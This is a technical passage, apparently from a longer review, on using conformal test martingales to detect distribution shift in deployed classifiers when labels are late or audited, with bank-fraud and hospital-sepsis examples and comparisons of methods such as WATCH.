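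#### What the comparison gives up

A test that ranks within labels cannot detect a change in how common the labels are (label shift). If the fraud rate doubles but frauds look the same as before, the p-values stay uniform. This doesn't matter if the goal is to monitor a yes-or-no classifier's recall and specificity (the share of honest payments that it passes). Both depend only on P(X given Y), so they can't change unless the inputs within some label do. Prati and de Faria watch these two quantities for that reason. Under label shift, their detector raised no more false alarms than it should, unlike detectors based on the overall error rate.

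The narrower comparison can lose a lot of evidence. On the USPS dataset of digits, using the same score and betting method, Vovk found that ranking within each digit reduced the ordinary martingale's final capital from more than 10¹⁸ to about 10¹⁰. He then ran a third martingale that gave every image the average score of its digit, so it could respond only to the order of the labels. It finished with more capital than the ordinary martingale, and he concludes that label shift alone could explain the non-exchangeability that the ordinary martingale detected.

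The bank can also run such a label-only test, taking the labels in the order of their inputs. If it took them in order of arrival, a lag that depends on the label would cause false alarms. With a threshold of 200 for each of the two tests, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%. The bank would learn about a change in the appearance of fraud first and about a change in the fraud rate a month later.

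A pure covariate shift can raise an alarm within a label, so the alarm doesn't prove a concept shift in the sense of a change in P(Y given X). For example, if a hospital admits more old patients, its septic patients will probably be older too, even if the risk at each age is the same. The flipped rule from the earlier example would also raise the alarm.

The remedy fails if the lag depends on more than the label. Suppose the bank confirms large frauds after 30 days and small ones after 60. The first frauds confirmed are then all large, and if their scores are unusual for frauds, the player can profit even though the stream hasn't changed. The bank could treat large and small frauds as two labels, so that the lag again depends only on the label, but each comparison set would then have fewer examples. If the bank doesn't know what determines the lag, it should go back to testing examples in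 the order of the inputs, with a deadline for labels.

### Labels that exist only after an audit

Many organisations never learn most of their labels and have to pay for the rest. The simplest plan is to audit a random tenth of all inputs. The audited pairs are exchangeable because the selection does not depend on their contents, so a martingale on them is valid. However, collecting the pairs takes about ten times as long, so a test that needs 120 pairs requires about 1,200 inputs. If labels arrive 500 inputs late, the alarm comes after about 1,700.

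Which inputs get labels may also depend on the inputs themselves, as long as the selection rule stays the same. Suppose a bank audits every payment above €1,000 and no others. The audited payments differ from the rest in the same way before and after monitoring begins. If all payments are independent draws from one distribution, the large ones are independent draws from the distribution of large payments. The same holds for a lender that learns outcomes only for the applicants it accepts, as long as its acceptance rule doesn't change.

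This kind of selection is a serious problem for estimating the model's overall error because, as Prati and de Faria warn, evaluating only the accepted cases gives a biased result. A martingale avoids false alarms because it compares selected cases with other selected cases, not with the whole population. But it cannot detect changes outside the selection, such as fraudsters moving to payments of €900.

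The selection rule must also apply to the reference set. If a hospital's archive includes all its old patients but it audits only new patients with a high predicted risk, the audited group will contain far more cases of sepsis than the archive, and the test will raise an alarm. The hospital should keep only the archived patients whom the rule would have selected. A lender that retrains its acceptance model mid-stream has the same problem, because the new model accepts different people. It would need either to build a new reference set from applicants accepted since the update, or to restrict both the old reference set and the stream to applicants whom both models would accept.

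#### Audits that follow an alarm

The most natural response to an alarm on the inputs, auditing the patients who seem to have caused it, can create a false shift in the labels. In the hospital where the model is wrong more often for older patients, random audits would find an average error of 20%, but auditing only patients aged 60 or older after an alarm on the inputs would find 35%. With the ideal bet and a large reference set, the martingale on errors would typically raise an alarm after about 76 of these audits, even though the model is no worse at any age than before.

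Staff could take the second alarm as confirmation that the change in the inputs was harmful, when it only reflects their own decision about whom to audit. The effect on false alarms in a stable stream is smaller. Suppose the input test and the label test each have a false alarm probability of at most 1%. If the audit rule changes only after an input alarm, the chance that the label test ever raises a false alarm is at most 2%. But if the hospital changes the rule as soon as the input test's capital reaches 5, the bound rises to 21%, because by Ville's inequality the capital can reach 5 in a stable stream with probability up to 20%.

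The hospital can avoid the problem by continuing the random audits as before, testing only those, and keeping the additional audits for diagnosis. It can also rank each audited patient only against other audited patients in the same age group. The guarantee then holds, by the same argument as for labels, even if the hospital changes how many patients it audits from each group, because the proportions no longer affect the ranks. The selection within each age group must still be random.

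A third option is to audit more patients without changing who is eligible. After an input alarm, the hospital might audit every new patient instead of one in ten, so it would need 120 inputs to collect 120 pairs instead of 1,200. This is safe because the hospital decides whether to audit each patient based on earlier patients, not on her own record. Similarly, a gambler in a fair game cannot improve her odds by choosing which rounds to sit out, as long as she decides before each round begins.

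Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, also audit more inputs when input monitors signal drift, but they select from inputs that have already arrived. Their system obtains labels for a random sample from a recent window and calculates an upper bound on the model's average loss in that window. If the bound exceeds a limit, the system no longer predicts unaided and may, for example, pass cases to a person. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is at or above the true average loss in every window. The key condition for this guarantee is that sampling must be uniform within the window, or within groups defined beforehand.

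That sampling plan suits a bound on the loss in one window, because the sample represents the window whatever the window contains. It suits a conformal martingale less well, because a window that looks strange by chance would contribute more labels than an ordinary one. Strange patients would then cluster among the labelled patients even if the stream were stable. A hospital that wants to use the additional labels in its martingale should therefore take them from patients who arrive after the signal. The bound of Lamaakal and colleagues also requires labels immediately or after a short, fixed delay. If sepsis outcomes took two months to confirm, the bound would describe the model's performance two months earlier.

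## How can evidence from inputs and from late labels be combined?

A hospital can run one martingale on inputs alone and another on completed pairs. As with the bank's two tests, the simplest safe rule is to raise an alarm when either martingale's capital reaches 2/α, which is 200 for α = 1%. If each martingale is valid on its own, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5% for each and 1% in total, however closely the two are related and however late the labels arrive.

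The higher threshold delays detection only slightly. In the hospital where the share of older patients rises from 50% to 80%, the ideal bet on inputs needs about 28 patients to reach 200, compared with 24 to reach 100. The ideal bet on errors needs about 230 labels instead of 200. The hospital can also divide the 1% unequally, for example with a threshold of 500 for inputs and 125 for labels if it cares more about errors.

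But the rule does not add evidence together, so it raises no alarm if both capitals stand at 150, although both are evidence of a change. Multiplying or averaging the capitals instead can go wrong.

### Multiplying and averaging

Multiplying the two martingales can count the same input twice. In the extreme case, the label score depends only on the input, so both martingales receive identical p-values. If each uses the bet 2 − 2p, each patient multiplies the product by (2 − 2p)², which averages 4/3 when nothing has changed. After 20 patients the expected product is about 315, rather than the 1 of a fair game. The product is the square of one martingale's capital, so it reaches 100 as soon as that capital reaches 10, which can happen with probability up to 10%.

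Even if the two p-values of each patient have a correlation of only 0.3, the same bets multiply the product by 1.1 per patient on average, or by about 117 over 50 patients. A threshold of 40,000 would restore the 1% guarantee, because the product can't reach it unless one capital has reached 200, but by then the safe rule has already raised the alarm.

The average of two capitals with expected value 1 also has expected value 1 at any time fixed in advance, but not necessarily at the moment of an alarm. This is because each martingale is fair only in its own filtration, and someone who sees both martingales has more information than either filtration contains.

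Suppose an input player and a label player each start with 1 and bet on the same roll of a twelve-sided die. The input player's bet pays 3 if the die shows 1 to 4, and she learns her result immediately. The label player's bet pays 4 if the die shows 5, 6 or 7, and she learns her result later. Both bets are fair. If the die shows 1 to 4, the players' average capital reaches 2 immediately, because the input player has 3 and the label player still has 1. If it shows 5, 6 or 7, the average reaches 2 later, when the players have 0 and 4. The average therefore reaches 2 with probability 7/12, but in a fair game this probability would be at most 1/2.

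This happens because the input player's loss rules out 1 to 4, which raises the label player's chance from 3/12 to 3/8. Late labels create the same situation in a hospital. If outcomes arrive 500 patients late, the hospital already has the records of the next 500 patients that the label test will process. When many of them happen to be older, the hospital can predict more errors than usual, even though nothing has changed.

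The average can still reach 100 only if at least one of the capitals is 100 or more, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2%. To guarantee 1% in this way, the hospital would have to wait until the average reached 200, and the safe rule never raises an alarm later than that.

#### Adjusters

Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, propose to convert each capital before averaging. The conversion uses an adjuster, which is an increasing function A with

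∫ A(x)/x² dx ≤ 1, where the integral runs from 1 to infinity

The hospital applies A to the highest value the capital has reached so far. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this maximum ever reaches x is at most 1/x, whatever else the hospital knows. In the worst case the maximum has density 1/x² above 1, and the integral is then the expected value of A. The adjusted capital therefore has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time, including one chosen using the other martingale. Averages of adjusted capitals also have this property.

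The conversion greatly reduces the measured evidence. With A(x) = √x − 1, a record of 10,000 counts as 99. With A(x) = 0.1 · x^0.9, it counts as 398, but a record of 100 counts as only 6, compared with 9 for the square-root version. For a simple alarm, the safe rule is usually quicker. Adjusters are more useful if the hospital wants a single measure of evidence that stays valid when the hospital uses everything it has seen to decide when to stop.

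### A product that is fair

We can multiply two capitals if their p-values are independent of each other. Vovk constructs such a pair of p-values from each completed observation. One ranks only the label, using a score that is the same for every observation with that label. The other ranks the observation among those with the same label, as the bank did when it compared frauds only with frauds. He proves that, under exchangeability, all the p-values of both kinds are independent and uniform, so the product of the two martingales is fair and needs a threshold of only 100.

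The proof adds one step to the argument that ordinary p-values are independent. If we know the first n observations but not their order, the label's p-value is uniform. If we then learn the last label, every observation with that label is still equally likely to have come last, so the p-value within the label is also uniform, whatever the label's p-value was.

The two kinds of p-value need separate random numbers for breaking ties. Vovk used the same random seed for both in his experiments, arguing that the results depend little on the seed. On the USPS digits, the product overtook the ordinary martingale after about 3,000 images and finished far above it. The theorem does not require the two scores to be related, so he could also combine a label test based on one score with a within-label test based on another. Such a combination produced the capital of 5.16 × 10⁴³ mentioned earlier, but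 he chose the two tests after plotting several martingales of each kind.

#### Inputs in the role of labels

Both of Vovk's p-values need the label, so neither gives an early warning. A hospital would prefer to reverse the roles of input and label, with one p-value for the input on arrival and another for the label given the input. This fails if the inputs are continuous, because no two patients have exactly the same record. Each patient's label is then compared only with itself, so its p-value is just the random number θ.

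It can work if the hospital sorts inputs into a few fixed groups. Vovk remarks that the "label" in his theorem may be any function of the observation with finitely many values, and gives a patient's sex as an example. It could equally be an age band. Each patient then has two p-values:

- On arrival, the hospital ranks her age band among the bands of all patients so far, with a score that depends only on the band.
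- When her outcome arrives, it ranks the model's error for her among the errors of patients in the same band, using only patients up to and including her.

By Vovk's theorem, all these p-values are independent and uniform. If every outcome arrives exactly 500 patients late, the computer gets the same p-values in a different but fixed order, so they remain independent. The hospital can then multiply today's band capital by the error capital of the pair completed today. This adapts Vovk's method, since he does not discuss lags. It is not valid if the lag depends on the outcome, because a missing label is then informative about the p-value to come. A deadline that gives all labels the same lag avoids that problem.

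With a shared filtration, averaging at a threshold of 100 is valid too. The best choice among the three rules depends on the capitals:

| Band capital | Error capital | Either reaches 200 | Average reaches 100 | Product reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | no | no | yes |
| 150 | 60 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.01 | 500 | yes | yes | no |

The last row is typical of a concept shift after a long quiet period. The bands have not changed, so the band player has lost most of her money, and multiplying by her capital hides the label player's gain. The average always raises an alarm at least as early as the safe rule. A hospital could also divide its starting capital equally among the band martingale, the error martingale and their product. That mixture reaches 100 in the last two rows, and would reach it in the first row once both capitals had grown to about 17.

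Grouping loses detail, so the band martingale can't detect that patients over 60 are now mostly over 80. Narrower bands would help, but splitting an archive of 1,000 patients into 20 bands leaves only about 50 patients in each comparison set.

### Reweighting the old patients

Within an age band, the error test is unaffected by changes in how common the bands are. WATCH, Prinster and colleagues' system, is designed to achieve the same effect without groups by giving more weight to old patients who resemble the new ones. It runs one martingale on inputs alone, scored by nearest-neighbour distance, alongside another on inputs paired with their labels, scored by the model's error.

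1. At first, both martingales use ordinary p-values.
2. When the input capital passes a preset threshold, WATCH stops adding pairs to the reference set and trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones.
3. The classifier's probabilities give an estimate of the density ratio, which says how much more common an input x has become. Each reference pair receives a weight proportional to its ratio.
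4. From then on, the label martingale bets on weighted p-values and raises the alarm if its capital reaches the threshold.

A weighted p-value is

p = (weight of scores above the new one) + θ · (weight of scores equal to it)

where the weights, including the new pair's own, add up to 1. With equal weights this is the ordinary conformal p-value. If the share of older patients rises from 50% to 80%, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for an older patient and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a younger one. The reference patients had an error rate of 20%, but after weighting it is 29%, exactly what the model's error becomes under a pure covariate shift. The weighted p-values then stay uniform, and the label martingale has nothing to gain.

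The weighted martingale tests two claims at once, that P(Y given X) is unchanged and that the estimated ratio is right. If a patient is unlike anyone in the archive, her own weight can be so large that WATCH compares her mostly with herself, and her p-value would be close to pure noise. When her weight exceeds a limit, WATCH sets θ to 0, which makes the p-value smaller. Prinster and colleagues do this so that an extreme shift raises the alarm sooner, but the p-values are then no longer uniform even if both claims are true.

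#### Benign shifts and corrupted images

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, an American survey of health-care costs with 33,005 records. After 500 observations, they made the sample younger and better educated, then continued for another 2,500. The shift was benign because the model's prediction intervals, designed to contain the true value 90% of the time, did so more often after it. The ordinary label martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. The weighted intervals also became narrower while keeping to the 90% target. These results are averages over 200 random seeds.

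A test on CIFAR-10-C used a mix of brightened and clean images. With the mildest brightening and more than half of the images clean, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. With medium brightening and 40% clean images, the weighted martingale's capital rose but stayed below the alarm threshold. With the strongest brightening and 30% clean images, the weighted martingale raised an alarm.

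At the highest level of corruption, the weighted martingale needed 130 images to detect the shift and the ordinary one needed 170, averaged over all kinds of corruption. It is surprising that a method that adapts to a shift also detects it sooner. This may be partly because the researchers mixed some corrupted images into the validation data to improve the weights, so the two methods did not start from the same data. The weighted martingale also raised only about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary one under mild shifts, which is a more convincing result.

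#### Delays after a concept shift

To create concept shifts, Prinster and colleagues altered the labels in three datasets by an amount that depended on the inputs. The table gives the average number of observations before an alarm, with the probability of a false alarm limited to 1%. The risk tracker is Podkopaev and Ramdas's method with its tolerance set to zero.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Risk tracker |
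|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Weighting therefore causes almost no slowdown when the inputs stay the same. The tracker takes three to five times as long, but it tests only whether the prediction intervals miss the true value more often than they should. The martingale also responds if they miss less often.

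The weighted martingale's advantage over the tracker shrinks if the user asks for an average run length instead. With an average of 20,000 observations between false alarms, the Shiryaev–Roberts version of the martingale took 102, 156 and 143 observations to detect the change, and the corresponding version of the tracker took 111, 154 and 193. The advantage also shrinks when labels arrive late. On the medical data, a lag of 500 observations raises the martingale's delay from 116 to 616 and the tracker's from 537 to 1,037, so the tracker takes less than twice as long.

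#### A corrected theorem

Earlier versions of the paper claimed that weighted p-values are independent for any distribution of the data, as long as the weights are correct. The current version withdraws that claim and adds a condition that the researchers call bag sufficiency. Under this condition, each new observation may depend on the earlier ones but not on their order.

The counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. If they are equal, the third is another fair toss, and if they differ, it copies the second. All three weighted p-values are uniform. But when p₂ is below 1/2, p₃ averages 5/12 instead of 1/2, so a player who bets 3/2 − p₃ in that case gains 8.3% on average. A covariate shift between independent observations satisfies the new condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

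Once reweighting begins, WATCH freezes the reference set, so the p-values become dependent, as with any fixed set. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem then applies only if each new pair gets a fresh reference set, or if the set is so large that its scores have exactly the true distribution. The theorem also takes the start of reweighting as given, although in practice the input capital determines it. A limit of 1% is therefore approximate for WATCH.

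Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, had already used weighted p-values to test whether P(Y given X) differs between two fixed samples. To avoid dependence between the p-values, they compare each new pair with its own batch of old pairs and never reuse a batch. With batches of 100, an archive of 10,000 old pairs is enough for only 100 new pairs.

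Their score, which estimates the ratio between the old and new densities of the label given the input, is also worth copying. With the true ratio and a large enough batch, the mean p-value differs from 1/2 whenever the two conditional distributions differ. Hu and Lei point out that the absolute error, which WATCH uses for numerical labels, does not guarantee this.

### Reading two alarms

The input martingale does more than start the reweighting. Together with the weighted label martingale, it suggests what kind of change has occurred:

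| Input alarm | Label alarm | Suggested diagnosis | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change | A change too small or too recent to detect |
| Yes | No | Mild covariate shift, handled by the weights | A concept shift with too few labels so far |
| No | Yes | Concept shift | A covariate shift that the input score missed |
| Yes | Yes | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights | Both kinds of shift, or a bad estimate of the ratio |

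In experiments on the medical survey, the average capitals over 200 runs matched the patterns expected for a mild covariate shift, an extreme covariate shift and a concept shift. A hospital would want to know how often a single run would lead to a wrong diagnosis of the shift, which the averages do not show.

Low power in the input test can by itself cause a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the distance to the nearest training record has the same distribution for patients over and under 60. If the share of older patients rises from 50% to 80%, the distribution of distances stays the same, and the input martingale raises no alarm. But the model's error rises from 20% to 29%, so the label martingale typically raises an alarm after about 200 labels. In the table, this combination suggests a concept shift, although the risk for each record has not changed. Reweighting would have prevented the label alarm,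 but it did not start because there was no input alarm.

The choice of bet can have the same effect. WATCH uses linear bets, and *Betting on Moments* explains that these respond only to a change in the mean p-value.

Two simultaneous changes are also misleading. Suppose the share of older patients rises to 80% and a new strain raises the model's error on them from 35% to 50%. The weighted estimate of the overall error is 29%, but the true error is 41%. Both martingales raise an alarm, and the table suggests an extreme covariate shift. The hospital might then add new patients to the training data and keep all the earlier ones, whose outcomes no longer reflect the current risk.

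A poor estimate of the ratio gives the same pattern without any concept shift. In a synthetic example by Prinster and colleagues, no straight line could separate the old inputs from the new ones, so logistic regression gave the wrong weights and the label martingale raised an alarm. When a neural network was used instead, it estimated the ratio well and there was no alarm. Before acting on two alarms, a hospital could therefore check whether the label martingale still raises an alarm with a different classifier.

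#### What late labels do to the diagnosis

If labels arrive 500 patients late, a change that affects the inputs may cause an input alarm after 28 patients, but the first label for a patient seen after the change arrives only after 500. For the roughly 470 patients in between, the alarms suggest a mild covariate shift, regardless of how the risk has changed. The diagnosis is meaningful only if both tests cover the same patients, so the hospital should wait until enough labels have arrived for patients seen since the change.

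The lag also makes it easy to apply the weights to the wrong patients. On the day of the input alarm, the labels coming in belong to patients from before the change. If the hospital starts reweighting that day, it compares the 20% error on these patients with a weighted reference of 29%. With the ideal bet, this mismatch alone would raise a label alarm after about 220 pairs, well before the first label from a patient after the change arrives. The hospital must therefore start the weights at the patient who triggered the input alarm and keep equal weights for everyone before her, however late their labels arrive.

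Prinster and colleagues note that a shift may look harmful at first because the classifier has seen too few new inputs to estimate the ratio. Late labels help slightly here, because with a lag of 500 the classifier can learn from about 500 new inputs before the first weighted p-value is due.

### Betting on predicted labels

WATCH uses unlabelled inputs only to work out the weights. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, bet on them directly. At each step, the tester receives a few labelled pairs and a larger batch of unlabelled inputs. She trains a model on the pairs and predicts the missing labels. She then does exactly the same with M artificial datasets drawn from the old distribution. If K₀ is a positive summary of the real predictions and K₁, …, K_M are the summaries for the artificial ones, her capital is multiplied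 by

(M + 1) · K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M)

If nothing has changed, the M + 1 datasets are exchangeable and this factor averages 1, however bad the predictions are. To detect a rise in how often a yes-or-no label is 1, the researchers use a summary that increases with the number of predicted 1s.

In their simulations, the share of 1s rose from 50% to 52%, and each step included 15 labelled pairs and 30 or 135 unlabelled inputs. Adding this bet to existing tests helped most when the input was only weakly related to the label. They also tested for a rise in private health insurance in California between 2017 and 2019, with 50 labelled and 100 unlabelled people per step. Their method detected the rise more often than a test that used only the labels.

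At each step, Tenzer and colleagues average their bet with others, using weights chosen from earlier results. This is safe because all the bets share one filtration, so each is fair given everything the tester has seen before. That is not true of two conformal martingales in separate filtrations.

By itself, a large capital shows only that the joint distribution of inputs and labels has changed. The tester cannot tell from the unlabelled inputs what kind of change occurred. She can conclude that P(Y) has changed only if she assumes that P(X given Y) has not, and that P(Y given X) has changed only if she assumes that P(X) has not. A hospital that wrongly assumed P(X) was unchanged could mistake an influx of older patients for a new strain.

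The method also needs artificial data from the old distribution. If the hospital estimates that distribution, the chance of a false alarm within t steps can exceed α by up to the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of all t steps of data. When labels arrive late, the same patient may be used as an unlabelled input today and as a labelled pair two months later. Her record then counts twice, and the later bet may not be fair. The hospital can avoid this by randomly assigning each new patient to only one of the two roles.

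### Confirming a proposed correction

Sometimes the inputs suggest a specific correction, and the late labels only have to confirm it. For example, a label-shift test might indicate that the share of septic patients has doubled from 10% to 20%. The hospital could adjust its predictions for this at once, then check the adjustment as outcomes arrive. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, provides a test for the second step. Let w(y) be the proposed new frequency of label y divided by the old one, and let Z(x) be the average of w(y) under the model's original prediction for x. Each outcome multiplies the capital by

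w(y) / Z(x)

which is the probability that the corrected model gave to the outcome, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. Here w is 2 for sepsis and 0.89 for no sepsis. For a patient with an original risk of 30%, Z is 1.22 and the corrected risk is 49%. If she develops sepsis, the capital is multiplied by 1.64, and if she does not, by 0.73. These average 1 if her risk really is 30%.

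The hospital must fix the correction before it sees the outcomes, and Choi requires any data used to choose the correction to be separate from the stream under test. A lag makes this easy. The hospital can choose the correction using inputs from the first week after an alarm, then test it on the outcomes of patients who arrive later.

A fixed correction can also be more accurate than a new estimate when labels are scarce. In Choi's simulations with ten labelled observations, the average prediction loss was 1.79 without a correction, 1.65 with a correction estimated from those ten and 1.59 with the right correction specified in advance. If the proposed correction is wrong, the test loses power, but the chance of a false alarm does not increase. High capital shows that the corrected predictions are better than the original ones, but the correction may still be too large or too small.

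Unlike a conformal martingale, this test depends on the original model being well calibrated. In simulations with a nominal limit of 5%, the test falsely confirmed a correction in about 3% of runs when the model's stated variance was right. That rate rose to 36% when the true variance was twice the stated one, and to 91% when it was four times as large. The sepsis model could cause a similar error if it had always understated risk. For example, if patients with a predicted risk of 30% had a true risk of 40% all along, the capital would grow by 9% per patient on average, and the hospital might confirm an outbreak that never happened.
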